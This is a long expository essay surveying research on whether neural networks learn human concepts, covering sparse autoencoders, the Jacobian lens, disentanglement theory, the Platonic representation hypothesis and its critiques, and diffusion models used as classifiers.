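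Cunningham and colleagues had reported that their features scored better than directions chosen in other ways, even on randomly chosen text. That comparison doesn't address the result from Heap and colleagues, who varied the network rather than the method of choosing directions. Intervention addresses it better, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish, and changing a feature inside it won't make it write about San Francisco. This defends the bridge feature, but not the many features supported only by a plausible description.

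Another problem is that the features in a dictionary depend on its size. The bridge feature came from the largest dictionary, while the smallest had a feature for famous sights, which responded to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. A larger dictionary can have separate features for things that a smaller one covers with a single feature, and the loss doesn't determine which size is correct. Even fixing the size may not determine the features. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, cites a paper called *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

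People also sort things at several levels, and nobody has to choose between "monument" and "Golden Gate Bridge". Cunningham and colleagues found that interpretability scores stayed much the same across dictionary sizes. Both points support treating individual features as concepts, but they don't support treating the number of dictionary entries as the number of concepts in Claude, because the dictionary is only one useful way to describe the activations.

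A linear probe is a simpler alternative to a dictionary. It is a direction in the model's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples, such as texts that mention a bridge and texts that don't. Some evaluations in 2025 found that simple methods of this kind matched or outperformed sparse autoencoders, and the title of one that *D-Scope* cites includes the words "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". This is a serious objection to using dictionaries to detect known concepts. It matters less for the question of whether models learn concepts, because a successful probe also shows that the model's activations carry the distinction. A dictionary can also reveal categories that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't do because researchers have to choose its concept in advance.

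### Layout first, then style

A diffusion model makes a picture in many steps, so one can also ask when a concept appears. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older model that generates pictures from written prompts. They ran it for 50 steps and trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features for a layer with 1,280 numbers at every position in the picture.

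Tinaz and colleagues decided against having a language model name the features, because its mistakes, for example in counting or spatial reasoning, could end up in the labels. They instead used vision networks to tag and outline the objects in finished pictures. A feature received an object's name if the region where the feature was active and the object's outlined region had an IoU above 0.5, ten times the minimum in the GAN study. The names still come from other models, and Tinaz and colleagues think the outlines were often less accurate than their own predictions late in the generation process.

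At the first step, the model's estimate of the final picture shows nothing recognisable, but the active features already predicted where the objects in the prompt would end up, with an average intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26. For two regions of equal size, that means an overlap of about 41 per cent. Part of the score may reflect how pictures are usually composed, since predicting that the main object will be in the middle is often roughly right. By the middle step the predictions had nearly stopped improving, though the features were still becoming more specific. In one picture, the final region for "church" no longer included the doors and windows, which seemed to have acquired their own features.

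The prompt specifies which objects to draw, so finding a feature for palm trees after a request for palm trees is unsurprising. The objects' positions are more interesting, because Tinaz and colleagues could recover a coarse layout at the first step even from activations produced with an empty prompt, though less accurately. At that point the network has only the random noise to work from, so the noise must already influence where things will go.

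To test whether the features affect the picture, they tried to move each of ten common objects, such as a dog or a book, into a chosen quarter of the picture. They added that object's directions inside the quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. In a separate test, they added a direction for a cartoon look, a painting, or sea and sand across the whole picture.

| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Picture closer to the chosen style |
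|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| End | 23% | 78% |

So layout can be changed at the beginning and is largely fixed by the middle. When the researchers tried to put a book in the upper left at the middle stage, a teacup there turned into a book, but the large book that filled most of the scene stayed where it was. The style figures are less reliable because an edit counted as a success if an automatic measure of similarity to the style rose at all, and an arbitrary change might pass that test about half the time. But the average rise was also about three times as large in the middle as at either end. Early attempts to change the style mostly rearranged the scene instead.

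The early edits had to be very strong, perhaps because some of the network's connections bypass the altered layer. Some features were also active in a particular corner or along an edge regardless of what the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder uses these features to reduce its error when it runs out of meaningful ones.

Researchers can't follow a single feature through the process if each stage has a separate dictionary. *SharedSAE* (2026) therefore uses one dictionary for all steps and for several parts of the network. It finds that the features representing a concept can change from one part of the network to another, and that some styles depend on many features at once. It also finds remnants of concepts after attempts to erase them from the model, so switching off a feature isn't enough to show that the concept is gone.

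*CASL* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model, uses labelled examples to tie selected features to categories that people have defined, and then changes those features to check the effect on the picture. This approach is sensible for editing faces, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned human categories by itself, because people supplied the categories.

### Words that a model could say

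Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, avoid the naming step by starting from words. For every token in the vocabulary they look for the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce this token now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses:

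$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation in the last layer at the same or a later position. The matrix records how a small change in the first affects the second, averaged over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying it by the model's output matrix gives one direction per token. The averaging matters because a direction might lead to the word "orange" in one text without being related to oranges in general.

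When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts that depended on an unstated intermediate step, with randomly chosen replacements. The answer changed as predicted in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

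Swapping the animal directions changed the number of legs the model gave. This is better evidence than getting it to produce the word "spider", which the spider direction was chosen to do. The spider direction might still have partly encoded "8", so Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers. The animal swap took effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

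A concept should also be useful for more than one question. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match China each time. Over 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The successes resemble Shea's example of keeping facts about birds under one concept, but nearly half the trials failed even at double strength. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers by another route or represents them in directions the lens doesn't find.

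Another experiment shows why coactivation isn't enough. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the direction for "Spanish" was active whatever task the researchers set. When they replaced it with the direction for "French", the model named French as the language and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence that the researchers had slipped in. The direction was active in every task, but it had a role in naming and reasoning about the language and little or none in writing it.

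Removing many word directions at once also affected some tasks much more than others. The researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the most extensive version, accuracy on questions that require several unspoken steps fell almost to zero, but the model judged the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before.

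Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results through global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They claim that language models have a small set of representations with a similar function, which the model can report, control and reason with. This set accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. They don't claim that language models share the brain's architecture, which depends on feedback loops that these models lack within a single pass, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

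Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's developers, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They write that they discussed the work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not entirely independent.

The lens's vocabulary is a more immediate limitation for the comparison with human concepts. The lens has one direction per token, so it has no single entry for "prompt injection", and a category without a name can't appear in it. Its matches with human words are partly built into the method, as they were in the GAN study. Some of its readings also make no sense to the researchers.

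The lens also doesn't show how concepts combine, because it only lists the active words. The list could be the same for "Anji loves Bryce" and "Bryce loves Anji", but the recombination requirement is about telling these apart. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well represent such relations in a form that a list of words can't show.

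## Whether training data alone determine the categories

López-Rubio's argument from generators trained on different scenes shows that the training photographs influence the categories, but not that they alone determine them. The generators' design and learning rule can also affect every result, even if they stay the same in every experiment.

Research on disentanglement examines the same problem in a simpler setting. A toy block may vary in size, colour and position from one picture to the next. A disentangled representation gives each factor its own variable, so making the block larger changes only one number.

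Xi Chen and colleagues proposed InfoGAN in 2016. Its generator receives a few "code" variables along with the usual random numbers. An additional network has to recover the codes from the finished picture, so each code needs a visible effect. On handwritten digits, one code came to select the digit, while others controlled its slant and stroke width.

Irina Higgins and colleagues followed in 2017 with beta-VAE, a version of the variational autoencoder, which is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. Beta-VAE penalizes the information in the list more heavily. Higgins and colleagues hoped that the description with the lowest penalty would use one number per factor.

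Neither method uses labels. If such methods worked reliably, the pictures alone might seem to reveal which factors to separate.

### Size, colour and a rotation

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the pictures alone can't reveal this. The simplest case needs only two factors. Suppose a program draws blocks from two numbers, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for colour on a scale from red to blue. It picks both independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables by rotating the old ones by 45 degrees:

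$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, this means they are independent. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normal variables. A second program could pick $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, convert them back into a size and a colour, and draw the block. Its pictures would have the same distribution as the first program's.

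But the second program has no separate control for size. Raising $u_1$ by 1 makes the block 0.71 units larger and 0.71 units redder. A learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them, so it has no reason to prefer size and colour to $u_1$ and $u_2$, for which English has no words. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that this problem remains even with infinite data.

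The full theorem holds for two or more independent factors and doesn't depend on the symmetry of the bell curve. Any such set of factors has infinitely many alternatives that produce the same pictures just as often, and in which every new variable depends on every old one. Locatello and colleagues call the result "perhaps unsurprising", since statisticians already knew of similar ones.

The rotation of AlexNet's units concerned a network that was already trained. The theorem goes further and applies to learning, because even a perfect fit to the data wouldn't favour the variables that people can name.

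### Twelve thousand models

A theorem about all possible data sets might not matter much for the ones researchers use. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested six methods, including beta-VAE, on seven sets of simple pictures, such as small shapes, toy cars and shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. They tried six settings of each method's main penalty and trained each version 50 times on each data set from different random starting points, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. These measures require the true factors, which were known because the makers of the data sets had chosen them.

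No method was consistently better than the others. The choice of method accounted for 37 per cent of the variance in scores, and method and penalty setting together accounted for 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random starting point, so a poor setting with a lucky starting point often beat a good setting with an unlucky one.

The researchers also looked for ways to pick out good models without knowing the true factors. Quantities that can be computed during training, such as the reconstruction error, were of little use. Reusing the settings that had worked best on another data set did at least as well as choosing a model at random in 59.3 per cent of trials, where 50 per cent would mean no benefit. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of the study, adds that the measures of disentanglement don't always agree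 with one another.

Disentangled representations are also supposed to make later learning easier. To check this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers on each model's representation and compared their accuracy after 100 examples with their accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably need fewer examples. This result is weaker than the others because few of the models were well disentangled, as the researchers acknowledge.

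These experiments give reason for caution about showcase examples. Even if one variable controls the slant of a digit in one run, another run of the same program may mix slant with width. The same caution applies to the object units in GANs because Bau and colleagues examined few generators, although some of their findings recurred across several types of scene.

### What could break the tie

The theorem implies that a model can learn human factors without labels only if something besides the distribution of pictures favours them. It doesn't rule out such learning in practice, and there are several candidates for what that something could be.

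A bias built into the learner can help determine the categories. If observations are weighted sums of independent factors that don't follow a bell curve, statisticians can recover the factors from the observations, but only because they assume the factors combine in this way. Image networks have biases too. Elhage and colleagues think one of them aligns features with single units in convolutional layers, which may be why the GANs had table units.

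Weak supervision is another candidate. Suppose somebody shows the learner pictures of two blocks and says only that the blocks have something in common. Both have colour 1, but their sizes are 0 and 2. The rotated variables both differ between the blocks: $u_1$ goes from −0.71 to 0.71 and $u_2$ from 0.71 to 2.12. If the learner assumes that related pictures share a factor, this pair favours size and colour over the rotated variables, although nobody has named either factor. Captions give much more help than this, so the theorem is a smaller obstacle for image generators that learn from text.

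Locatello and colleagues also suggest training on sequences of events and letting the learner act. A child who pushes a block changes its position but not its colour. If actions usually change one factor at a time, the learner can use them to tell which factors are separate, which it couldn't do from unrelated photographs alone.

### The same picture from differently organised networks

Two networks can also produce the same output from differently organised parts. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws a single picture. It receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs a colour, so running it on every pixel gives the whole picture. Recording a hidden unit's activity at every pixel gives a second picture, which shows everything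 that unit does.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and a program altered the networks behind them to make the next generation. Over many generations, abstract patterns turned into skulls, butterflies and cars. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train other networks to reproduce the same images. This standard training method repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

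The two networks produced nearly identical outputs using different hidden units. In the evolved butterfly network, most units showed simple, symmetrical patterns that followed the shape of the butterfly. In the network trained by gradient descent, the patterns were irregular and lacked this symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the shape of a wing, in several disconnected places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. In a larger image generator, for example, the units that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

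Changing a single weight shows the difference. The change can widen both wings of a butterfly if they depend on the same units, but it makes the butterfly lopsided if each wing has its own units. Kumar and colleagues report a "dramatic advantage" for the evolved networks in varying underlying concepts. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly describes how changing individual weights in Picbreeder networks tends to alter the whole picture in a meaningful way.

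A network can draw a symmetrical butterfly without having anything inside it that corresponds to symmetry. But the evolved networks don't show that a learner given only a picture would find human categories, because people chose the parents of every generation. A network was more likely to be picked again if small changes to it produced varied and recognisable pictures, so visitors to the website were selecting for well-organised internal structure without seeing it. The networks also had building blocks suited to the task, such as a bell-shaped function that makes a pattern symmetrical in one step.

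It is uncertain how far the comparison extends to large models. A network that draws only one butterfly gains nothing from a reusable wing, but reusing parts might make a model that draws millions of different pictures more efficient. Kumar and colleagues present the claim about large models as a hypothesis and use the small networks as an analogy.

Follow-up work suggests that gradient descent alone doesn't explain the irregular units. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. The resulting butterfly network had much more regular units and drew almost the same picture.

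They also tried the method on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with a finite number of problems. In a typical run without the added reward, a small network similar to a language model learned its training problems in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve problems it hadn't seen. With the reward, the median time to solve the unseen problems fell by a factor of about 12. Both versions trained on the same problems, so the improvement came from the preference for regularity that the researchers had added. It is still unknown whether the method helps in large language models.

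### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are becoming more alike, and hypothesise that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If training data barely constrained how a network is organised, separately trained networks should instead differ a great deal. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the models are supposed to be recovering the things that cast them.

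To compare two models, Huh and colleagues ask which items each one places close together. They take $n$ items, find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in both models, and count how many the two lists share:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_k^{A}(i) \cap N_k^{B}(i) \rvert}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of item $i$ in model $A$. If four of the ten nearest neighbours of a harbour photograph are the same in both models, the photograph contributes 0.4. The method also works for a vision model and a language model that share no inputs. The vision model receives pictures from Wikipedia, the language model receives their captions, and the comparison treats each picture and its caption as one item.

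Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a varied set of tasks agreed more with one another than the weaker ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, and more detailed captions increased this agreement. However, the highest score between vision and language was only about 0.16, where 1 is full agreement. This means that when a vision model and a language model each listed an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, the two lists shared about 1.6 neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

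"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why different models' representations converge. A model that has to solve many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. A larger model is more likely to find the best of them. And deep networks tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further. Model size and the bias toward simplicity are properties of the learner, so even under this hypothesis, convergence depends on more than the training data.

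Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. A learner observes pairs of events and has to tell those that occurred close together from random pairs. Under suitable conditions, the best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

where the left side is the inner product, a measure of similarity, and the fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If gulls and harbours occur together four times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is 1.39. This is true whether the learner sees them or reads about them, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Both learners then arrive at the same table of similarities.

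This argument doesn't contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Rotating a representation leaves all its inner products and distances unchanged, so two models could agree perfectly about which blocks are similar even if only one had separate variables for size and colour. The data may determine which things belong together without determining which parts of a network stand for them. Evidence of agreement therefore supports the claim that models learn human concepts in the sense of sharing a way of sorting things, but not in the stronger sense of having one identifiable part per concept.

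The condition about pictures and descriptions is unrealistic, as Huh and colleagues admit. A photograph can have many different captions, and no photograph can show that someone believes in freedom of speech.

### Support from brains and from mixed models

Some work supports the hypothesis. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared vision models with brain scans of people viewing the same photographs. They trained a linear formula to predict the brain's responses from each model's representation. In some higher visual areas, the typical model reached about 60 per cent of the highest score possible given the noise in the scans. Models that classified pictures better also predicted the brain's responses better and were more similar to one another.

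All three properties were associated with a low local dimension, meaning that a picture's close neighbours vary in few directions. Larger models and more training data lowered this dimension. The finding fits a common tendency among good models, but quality was measured by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Models that are good at human categories would probably resemble human brains a little more than models that are bad at them.

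Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took Gemma 3's internal pattern for a word such as "Jupiter" and searched for an image that produced a similar pattern. Even at the first layer, another model could recognise the subject of more than half of the images for animals and activities when told what type of thing to look for. This is good evidence that words and pictures share directions in Gemma 3. But its developers trained it on both, so the result is weak evidence about whether models trained on separate data converge.

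Stronger evidence comes from matching pictures to words without any examples of correct pairs. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched classes of pictures to words using only how similar the classes are to one another in a vision model and how similar the words are to one another in a language model. On a standard test with ten classes, the method got 51.1 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. It could beat chance only because the similarities among things like cats, dogs and trucks are partly the same in both models. Ten very different classes are an easy case, though, and the similarities might match less well for ten breeds of dog.

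### How much convergence is left after corrections

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two purely statistical reasons why unrelated models can appear similar. First, some similarity measures compare the whole arrangement of items rather than just the nearest neighbours, and their scores rise with the number of units per layer even when the representations are random. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of scoring high by luck.

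The correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole comparison many times, and find the score $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

If the raw score is 0.40 and shuffled captions often reach 0.30, the corrected score is 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of the entire arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour agreement. They conclude that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

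*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour agreement is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and use them. To separate the two, the paper connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two models share. This is meant to be a global measure that ignores distances. It still showed convergence after correction, so the paper attributes the difference in results to the use of distances rather than to whether a measure is local or global.

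That conclusion is plausible but not quite secure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half of the tree. Part of the supposedly global agreement may therefore be agreement about nearest neighbours again. In the strictest test for distances, a shared link also counts for almost nothing if the models' distances differ by 1 per cent, and it would be odd to expect two independent models to pass. The trend gradually flattens as the requirement gets stricter, which is more telling than the result of the strictest test alone.

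A more serious problem is the small number of items. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be any other vehicles, because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison but draws neighbours from up to 15 million captioned pictures. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the two don't match even though both are sensible.

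As the collection of items grew, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection can't explain the whole drop. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1 per cent of the items, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. They therefore think the neighbour agreement found by Gröger and colleagues isn't really local, since ten neighbours among about a thousand items are also 1 per cent, which is a coarse grouping.

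Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 models to see whether newer language models continue the 2024 trend. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the stronger recent models didn't get closer to vision models as the old trend line predicted. Guessing the average closeness for every model would have been more accurate than using the line. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models all came from a single family, so better ones might still raise the limit on how close the two kinds of model can get.

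Short captions might explain the remaining gap, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. To check, the researchers had a model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between vision and language models rose at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Measured on the full ordering of similarities, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. When the researchers averaged all the pictures of each class and compared only the classes, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

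This counts against the Platonic hypothesis, because a shared model of reality should include the details. It counts less against the claim that models learn human categories, because vision and language models do share coarse groupings such as "car" and "dog". They differ more over which two dogs are most alike, and people's own answers to that question may depend on whether they are looking at the dogs or reading about them.

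### Why models might agree

Even if representations converged completely, we would still need to explain why. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

One explanation is that the categories exist in the world. Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for groupings that reflect the structure of nature rather than human interests. Chemical elements are the usual example. Anyone who studies matter closely enough should end up distinguishing gold from lead. Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

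The AI researcher John Wentworth has proposed a broader version, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He observes that most details of a system have no effect far away from it. The positions of individual molecules in a balloon make no difference to someone across the room, but the balloon's size and temperature might. He hypothesizes that most physical systems have short summaries like these, that people's everyday concepts largely correspond to them, and that many different kinds of learner would arrive at roughly the same ones. All these learners might share a bias toward information that matters at a distance, which would supply what the data lack under the theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

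The models may instead agree because people made their data. Photographers take pictures of things that interest people, and captions describe those pictures in words that people already have. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data should produce agreement at the level of categories. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure but reject the Platonic interpretation, partly because all the data come from human life on Earth. The structure might also come from the algorithms that compute the representations or from the way human brains process information. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often try to build systems that behave like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

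The two explanations are hard to separate because many categories fit both. Sofas, for example, aren't a natural kind, since they exist only because people like to sit on them. But the sofas people have made resemble one another more than they resemble lamps, and any learner that sees enough living rooms could detect this resemblance.

Animals offer some independent evidence because they learn to see without captions. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Cichy and colleagues that compared how the brains of people and macaques responded to the same 92 pictures of objects. Pictures that evoked similar responses in one species tended to evoke similar responses in the other. This counts against the idea that language alone creates the shared grouping, but the similarity could still be inherited, since humans and macaques have closely related visual systems. A better test would use a very different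 learner, trained on recordings that no person had framed, selected or described. If it still grouped things roughly as people do, human-made data could not explain the agreement.

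## Image generators used as classifiers

Measures of neighbour agreement compare the internal representations of two networks. Researchers can also compare behaviour, by having people and models name the same pictures and checking whether they rely on the same cues and fail on the same pictures. Image generators aren't built to name pictures, but in 2023 researchers found a way to use a diffusion model as a classifier without further training.

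Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tried this with Stable Diffusion and with Imagen, a generator from Google. They add noise to a picture and have the model restore it once for each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of an elephant". The caption that leads to the most accurate restoration is the model's answer. A fitting caption should help the model fill in the detail that the noise has destroyed. In symbols, the chosen label is

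$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\, w_t\, \lVert x - \tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y, t) \rVert^2 \,\right].$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is a noisy version, and $\tilde{x}_\theta$ is the restoration under label $y$. The noise level $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and the weight $w_t = e^{-7t}$ makes the least noisy versions count most. The error stands in for the probability of the picture given the caption, which a diffusion model can't calculate exactly. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, the label that makes the picture most probable is also the most probable label given the picture.

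Suppose the picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The weights in this table are real, but the errors are invented:

| Caption | Error at $t=0.1$ (weight 0.50) | Error at $t=0.5$ (weight 0.03) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10.0 | 60 | 3.40 |
| Elephant | 10.8 | 70 | 3.75 |
| Clock | 12.0 | 90 | 4.35 |

The model's answer is "cat". But the errors also depend on the random noise. If each caption had its own noise, and that noise added 2 to the error for "cat" at the lower level, its average error would be 3.90 and "elephant" would win. Clark and Jaini therefore use the same noisy picture for every caption, which cut the number of restorations they needed by a factor of about 100. Dropping unlikely labels early gave a further 8- to 10-fold reduction. The method is still too slow for everyday use.

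The resulting classifiers were competitive with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), which describes the same approach, found that diffusion models were still worse at plain recognition than models trained to tell things apart, but better at reasoning about how the elements of a scene combine.

The method can show how a model applies the categories it has learned. It can't show that categories arise without words, because the generators learned from captions and the researcher supplies the labels.

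### Shape against texture

The cat with elephant skin comes from the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. A program combines the outline of one object with the surface of another, and the set contains 1,200 such pictures from 16 categories. The shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that follow the outline and $N_{\text{texture}}$ those that follow the surface. Answers that fit neither drop out. A model that gives 570 shape answers and 30 texture answers has a shape bias of 95 per cent, but so does a model that gives 57 and 3 and talks nonsense the rest of the time.

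People have an average shape bias of 96 per cent, and individuals range from 92 to 99. Most classifiers relied on texture instead, and ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, scored 21 per cent. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported 99 per cent for Imagen, 93 per cent for Stable Diffusion and 92 per cent for Parti. No earlier model had matched people on this test. The result doesn't depend on scoring by restoration, because Parti, which isn't a diffusion model, builds a picture piece by piece and gives the picture's probability directly.

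The size of the generators' lead depends on how many captions CLIP used for each label. CLIP scored 57 per cent when the researchers averaged over 80 captions per label, but 80 per cent with a single caption, which is what the generators received. When both used a single caption, the generators led by 12 to 19 points rather than 35 to 42.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise caused the preference for shape. Noise hides fur and wrinkles before it hides outlines, so learning to remove it may make a network rely on outlines. They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures, and its shape bias rose from 21 to 57 per cent, or to 78 per cent when they also added noise during the test. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Parti learned without it. A network can also evidently gain a human-like shape bias without becoming more human-like overall. When the ResNet's shape bias reached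 78 per cent, its accuracy on unusual pictures fell from 56 to 43 per cent, and its mistakes resembled people's less than before.

### Errors on the same pictures

To compare the models' mistakes with people's, Jaini and colleagues used a benchmark of 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with distorted colours or added noise. Ninety people had given 85,120 answers in a laboratory. Imagen named 71 per cent of the pictures correctly, Stable Diffusion 69 per cent and Parti 58 per cent. All three were much worse than people at rotated pictures. They also had trouble drawing an upside-down dog, which suggests that the weakness is in the models and not just in how the researchers extracted answers.

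Two observers with similar accuracy may still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how often both are right or both are wrong, corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

If a person and a model each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so $p_{\text{exp}} = 0.68$. If they are instead both right on 69 and both wrong on 9, then $p_{\text{obs}} = 0.78$ and $\kappa = 0.31$. The model is then wrong on 9 of the 20 pictures the person gets wrong, compared with 4 expected by chance. Imagen's average $\kappa$ on the benchmark is also 0.31.

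The measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and the model mistakes it for an oven, they count as agreeing.

Imagen's agreement with people was a record 0.31, but CLIP scored 0.28, ahead of the other two generators, Stable Diffusion (0.26) and Parti (0.23). All four models were well below the agreement among people. The generators stood out more on the cue-conflict pictures, where their errors were closer to those of people than to those of ordinary classifiers.

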